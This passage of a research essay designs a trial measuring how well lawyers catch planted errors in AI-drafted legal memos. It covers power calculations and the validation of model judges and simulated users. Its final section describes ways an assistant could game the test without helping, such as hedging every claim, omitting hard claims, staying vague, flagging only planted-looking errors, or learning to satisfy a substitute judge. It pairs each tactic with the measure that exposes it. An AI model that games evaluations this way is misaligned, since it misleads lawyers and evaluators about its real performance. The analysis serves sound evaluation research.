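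Planting good errors takes several attempts. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so easy that it didn't distinguish between the systems, and to make it harder, Litvak had to delete text as well as change it. The best system caught 71 errors in the final set. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions.

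Deleting a sentence doesn't always create an omission, because a document may state the same fact elsewhere. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note. A panel of AI models rejected 44% of the attempts, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. For a legal memo, two lawyers who aren't taking part in the test could confirm that the missing decision matters and that nothing in the text hints at it.

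*From Process to Evidence* argues that a lawyer can find an omission only by redoing the work that the tool was meant to do. The trial could test this by comparing how many missing decisions lawyers find with and without a list of the assistant's searches and their end dates. If they found more with the list, they could avoid redoing some of the work.

Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones. On the same hardware designs, the AI reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* missed nine of 504 planted bugs but 28 of 504 bugs that a language model had written by itself. AI reviewers in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Planted errors may disturb the text around them. Human raters in *Beyond Imitation* judged that 34% of 50 planted contradictions didn't follow coherently from the sentences beside them. Both comparisons of planted and real errors tested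 AI reviewers, but a lawyer could also notice a planted error because the sentence is awkward.

Errors from actual drafts would be better to reuse, particularly those from drafts that professionals accepted. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found fewer errors in drafts that clinicians had used (0.27 per draft) than in those they had discarded (0.69). But a few subtle kinds of error, including failures to escalate the patient's care, were slightly more common in the used drafts. These errors are good candidates for a trial, once a clinician has confirmed them.

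The errors should vary in how hard they are to spot, because lawyers might catch every blatant one whichever presentation they see. The researchers need many errors, perhaps forty, with each lawyer seeing four. If every lawyer saw the same four, one oddly worded quotation could decide the result.

### Rare errors, real deadlines and a group without AI

One memo in three would contain a planted error, which is realistic for some products. *One note in three* found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 AI-written clinical notes. But with five claims per memo, the twelve memos would have four errors in sixty claims, or one in fifteen. To lower the rate to one in fifty with the same four errors, each lawyer would have to review forty memos, which would take ten hours at the same pace. One in 500 would take a hundred hours.

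The trial will probably overstate the catch rate in ordinary work, because people miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect). *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students missed 51.1% of cancerous blood cells when one image in ten showed one. In the paper's own field experiment, giving participants feedback on practice images, half of them positive, reduced misses. Lawyers in the trial should therefore get no feedback until the end, because it could make them more alert than they would be at work.

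A firm could also plant errors in its ordinary drafts over several months, as researchers did with mammograms. A colleague who knew about each error would have to remove it before the document left the office.

The deadline matters because the two presentations differ mainly in how long they take to check. At the times assumed earlier for the Ortiz memo, fully checking twelve memos would take fourteen hours with fluent paragraphs and two hours with separate claims. In three hours, lawyers with the paragraphs could do about a fifth of the checking. Without a limit, they might stay late and catch as many errors as the lawyers with separate claims, and the two groups would differ only in time spent. One limit for all twelve memos is more realistic than fifteen minutes for each, because a busy lawyer also has to decide which memos need more attention.

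A third group should write memos from the same files without AI. They have no draft to correct, so they can be compared with the other groups only on the errors in their final memos and the time they take. Writing is slower, so each of them might do four memos instead of twelve. This group would show whether the assistant saves time at all. Dartmouth's account of patient messages gives some reason to doubt that it does.

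Comparing AI drafts with handwritten notes would also show which errors people make anyway. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit that found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. Six physicians wrote notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. That suggests most of these omissions were unimportant, though it could also mean that doctors and the AI overlook the same things. The audit also found one invention, a record of procedures that nobody had performed, and five of the six physicians removed it.

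### How many signers the trial needs

Suppose lawyers catch 50% of planted errors in the fluent memos, and the firm wants to be able to detect a rise to 65%. The *power* of a trial is its chance of detecting an improvement of that size if it exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, and if every result is independent, the number of planted errors each group has to review is about

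7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

The 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level. A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 170.

One lawyer's results on the four errors aren't independent, because a careful lawyer tends to catch more of them. If the correlation between results is 0.2, the trial needs 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many errors. That makes 272 errors per group, or 68 lawyers. The table shows how the number of lawyers per group changes under other assumptions.

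| Errors per lawyer | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 102 | 128 |
| 4 | 43 | 68 | 107 |
| 8 | 22 | 51 | 96 |

At a correlation of 0.2, doubling the errors per lawyer from four to eight reduces each group by only 17 lawyers and makes errors twice as common. With four errors per lawyer, two groups of 68 lawyers working three hours at $200 an hour would cost $81,600, about as much as four signed errors in the cost model.

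The firm could roughly halve the number of lawyers it needs by giving each lawyer six memos in each presentation, with two errors in each set. The trial would then compare each lawyer's results across the two presentations, and 68 lawyers in total could be enough. However, lawyers who have seen the dismissal letter beside a claim may start looking for such letters when they read the paragraphs too. Half of the lawyers should therefore start with each presentation, and the researchers should check whether each lawyer's first six memos alone give the same result.

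Neither version can give precise results for each kind of error separately. With one omission per lawyer, the smallest rise in the catch rate for omissions that two groups of 68 could reliably detect is about 23 percentage points. Detecting a 15-point rise would take 170 lawyers per group.

Ignoring the correlation between one person's tasks also makes results look too certain. Lijo simulated studies in which 16 workers did 15 tasks each. When the analysis treated every task as independent, intervals that should have contained the true answer 95% of the time did so only 88% of the time. The analysis should also allow for some errors being harder to catch than others. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) did this by sorting its results into 145 groups, one for each error.

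### Cheaper substitutes

Developers can't hire 136 lawyers every time they change a model. One substitute is a weaker language model, which reads the memo and its evidence and flags likely errors. This assumes that a busy lawyer should be able to spot the errors a weak model can. Another substitute is a person with less training and little time, such as a law student who has three minutes per claim. A student could check dates and quotations well enough, but might not recognise that a cited decision concerns a different question.

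Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, used weaker models to measure whether a model's explanations help a reader judge its answers. They sorted the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the reader judged it correctly without the explanation. Their score is the reader's accuracy with the explanation, averaged across the four groups, so a reader who accepts every answer scores 50% even if the model is right 90% of the time.

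One study compared three models with 19 students on maths problems. In the best setups, agreement between the models and the students, corrected for chance, was about 0.5, where 1 is perfect. But the results were misleading when the models' ability didn't match the students'. When the models had no room to reason, explanations raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. The students' accuracy was 83.6% without explanations and 80.9% with them. A developer who tested only the models would have concluded that the explanations helped a lot.

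The choice of model also matters. On the harder questions in Zhang and colleagues' simulated dialogues, one verifier accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones, while another accepted 74% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

Evidence on model judges in law is mixed. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert, but the sample of 30 documents was too small for a reliable estimate. *AppellateGen* (2026) reports better results from 50 cases and four experts, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.77 depending on which quality they rated. Experts don't always agree with each other either. When experts compared research reports in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), the model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, but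 the test used only ten pairs.

These studies measure whether a model agrees with experts about what is right or good, but a model that stands in for signers has to miss the errors that signers miss. Suppose lawyers catch 50% of errors in the fluent memos and 65% in the separate claims. A strong model that caught 95% in both would be an excellent judge, but using it in the test would show no difference between the two presentations.

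Models and people can differ widely in how well they catch omissions. Fox and colleagues gave model judges a transcript with two versions of a clinical note, one of them flawed. Across eight designs, the judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in the trial by Biro and colleagues, by contrast, caught omissions about as often as factual errors. An assistant trained against such a judge would get almost no reward for helping people find omissions.

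The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version still missed most of the notes with an omission, flagging 36.9% of them and 6.2% of clean notes.

Models may also divide their effort differently from people. A lawyer with ninety minutes would probably check a few of the figures in a financial brief. Lijo had an AI reviewer check such briefs, with a stated penalty for looking up each of nine figures and another for letting an error through. When given the true error rate, the reviewer looked up either none or all nine in 96% of reviews.

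Simulated users, which are models that play the part of ordinary people, have a similar problem. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared them with people deciding whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. The best model's reliance rates differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subject areas, such as maths and law, were off by 8.3 points. Assuming no differences would give an error of 4.6 points, and repeating the human study would give an error of about 3.5. The paper tested fairly old open models, so newer ones may do better.

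*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made AI agents look worse than real customers did on hard tasks and better on moderately hard ones. In web design, *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found that simulated users could overlook mistakes that many real people made. By contrast, *MirrorBench* (2026) cites a study in which simulated users ranked assistants much as people did, but only for maths tutoring and writing documents.

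### Validating a substitute before training

A developer could test a substitute in four steps before and after using it as a training reward:

1. Run the human trial with several presentations, including one that should mislead people, such as a memo with confident explanations for its wrong claims.
2. Give the substitute the same memos and compare its catches and misses with the lawyers', error by error. A fair target is how well half of the lawyers predict the other half. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used a similar standard: five experts relabelled a sample of the judge's decisions without seeing its labels, and the researchers compared its agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other.
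3. Use new memos to test whether the substitute predicts the differences between presentations, separately for each kind of error. It should at least do better than assuming that presentation makes no difference, which Wang and Hu's simulated users failed to do.
4. After training, repeat the human trial with new lawyers and memos. If the substitute's score has risen but the lawyers' catch rate hasn't, the model has learned to satisfy the substitute.

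The developer could also train a model to produce errors that the substitute misses, like the misleading prover of Kirchner and colleagues, and show its outputs to lawyers. The substitute is too weak if the lawyers catch errors that it accepts, and too strong to predict what they will sign if it catches errors that they accept.

### Passing the test without helping

The main trial holds the drafts constant, so the assistant can't improve its result by changing what the memo claims. It could do so once developers use the test to compare or train models that write their own drafts. For example, an assistant could leave claim 2 out of the Ortiz memo, which would remove the misused *Pell* decision and save the lawyer some checking. But the lawyer would then have no answer when the employer said it dismissed Ortiz for poor performance.

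| What the assistant does | Result that improves | Measure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges every claim | Share of wrong claims with a warning | Needless corrections, minutes, and whether wrong claims get stronger warnings than right ones |
| Adds unnecessary citations | Trust ratings | Minutes, and the share of citations that support their claims |
| Leaves out hard but necessary claims | Errors per memo and minutes | Share of the necessary claims, from a list that experts write beforehand, in the signed memo |
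| Makes claims too vague to be wrong | Errors per memo and citation support | Blind ratings by experts of whether the memo answers the client's question |
| Lists every possible omission | Omissions caught | Minutes and needless additions |
| Flags only errors that look planted | Catch rate for planted errors | Unplanted errors remaining in signed memos |

Changing only the style of an assistant's output may not be enough to pass the test. Zhu and colleagues found that neither rewording explanations nor adding calibrated expressions of confidence consistently helped their model raters judge answers. The raters did better when the explanations included new information, such as the results of an outside fact check.

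The developer also needs new errors for each round of testing, because a model could learn the old ones. Litvak published all 100 errors and accepts that this made them useless as a test, but expects that other researchers could easily repeat the exercise with ten new papers. A law firm could use memos from recently closed cases, with the clients' permission.
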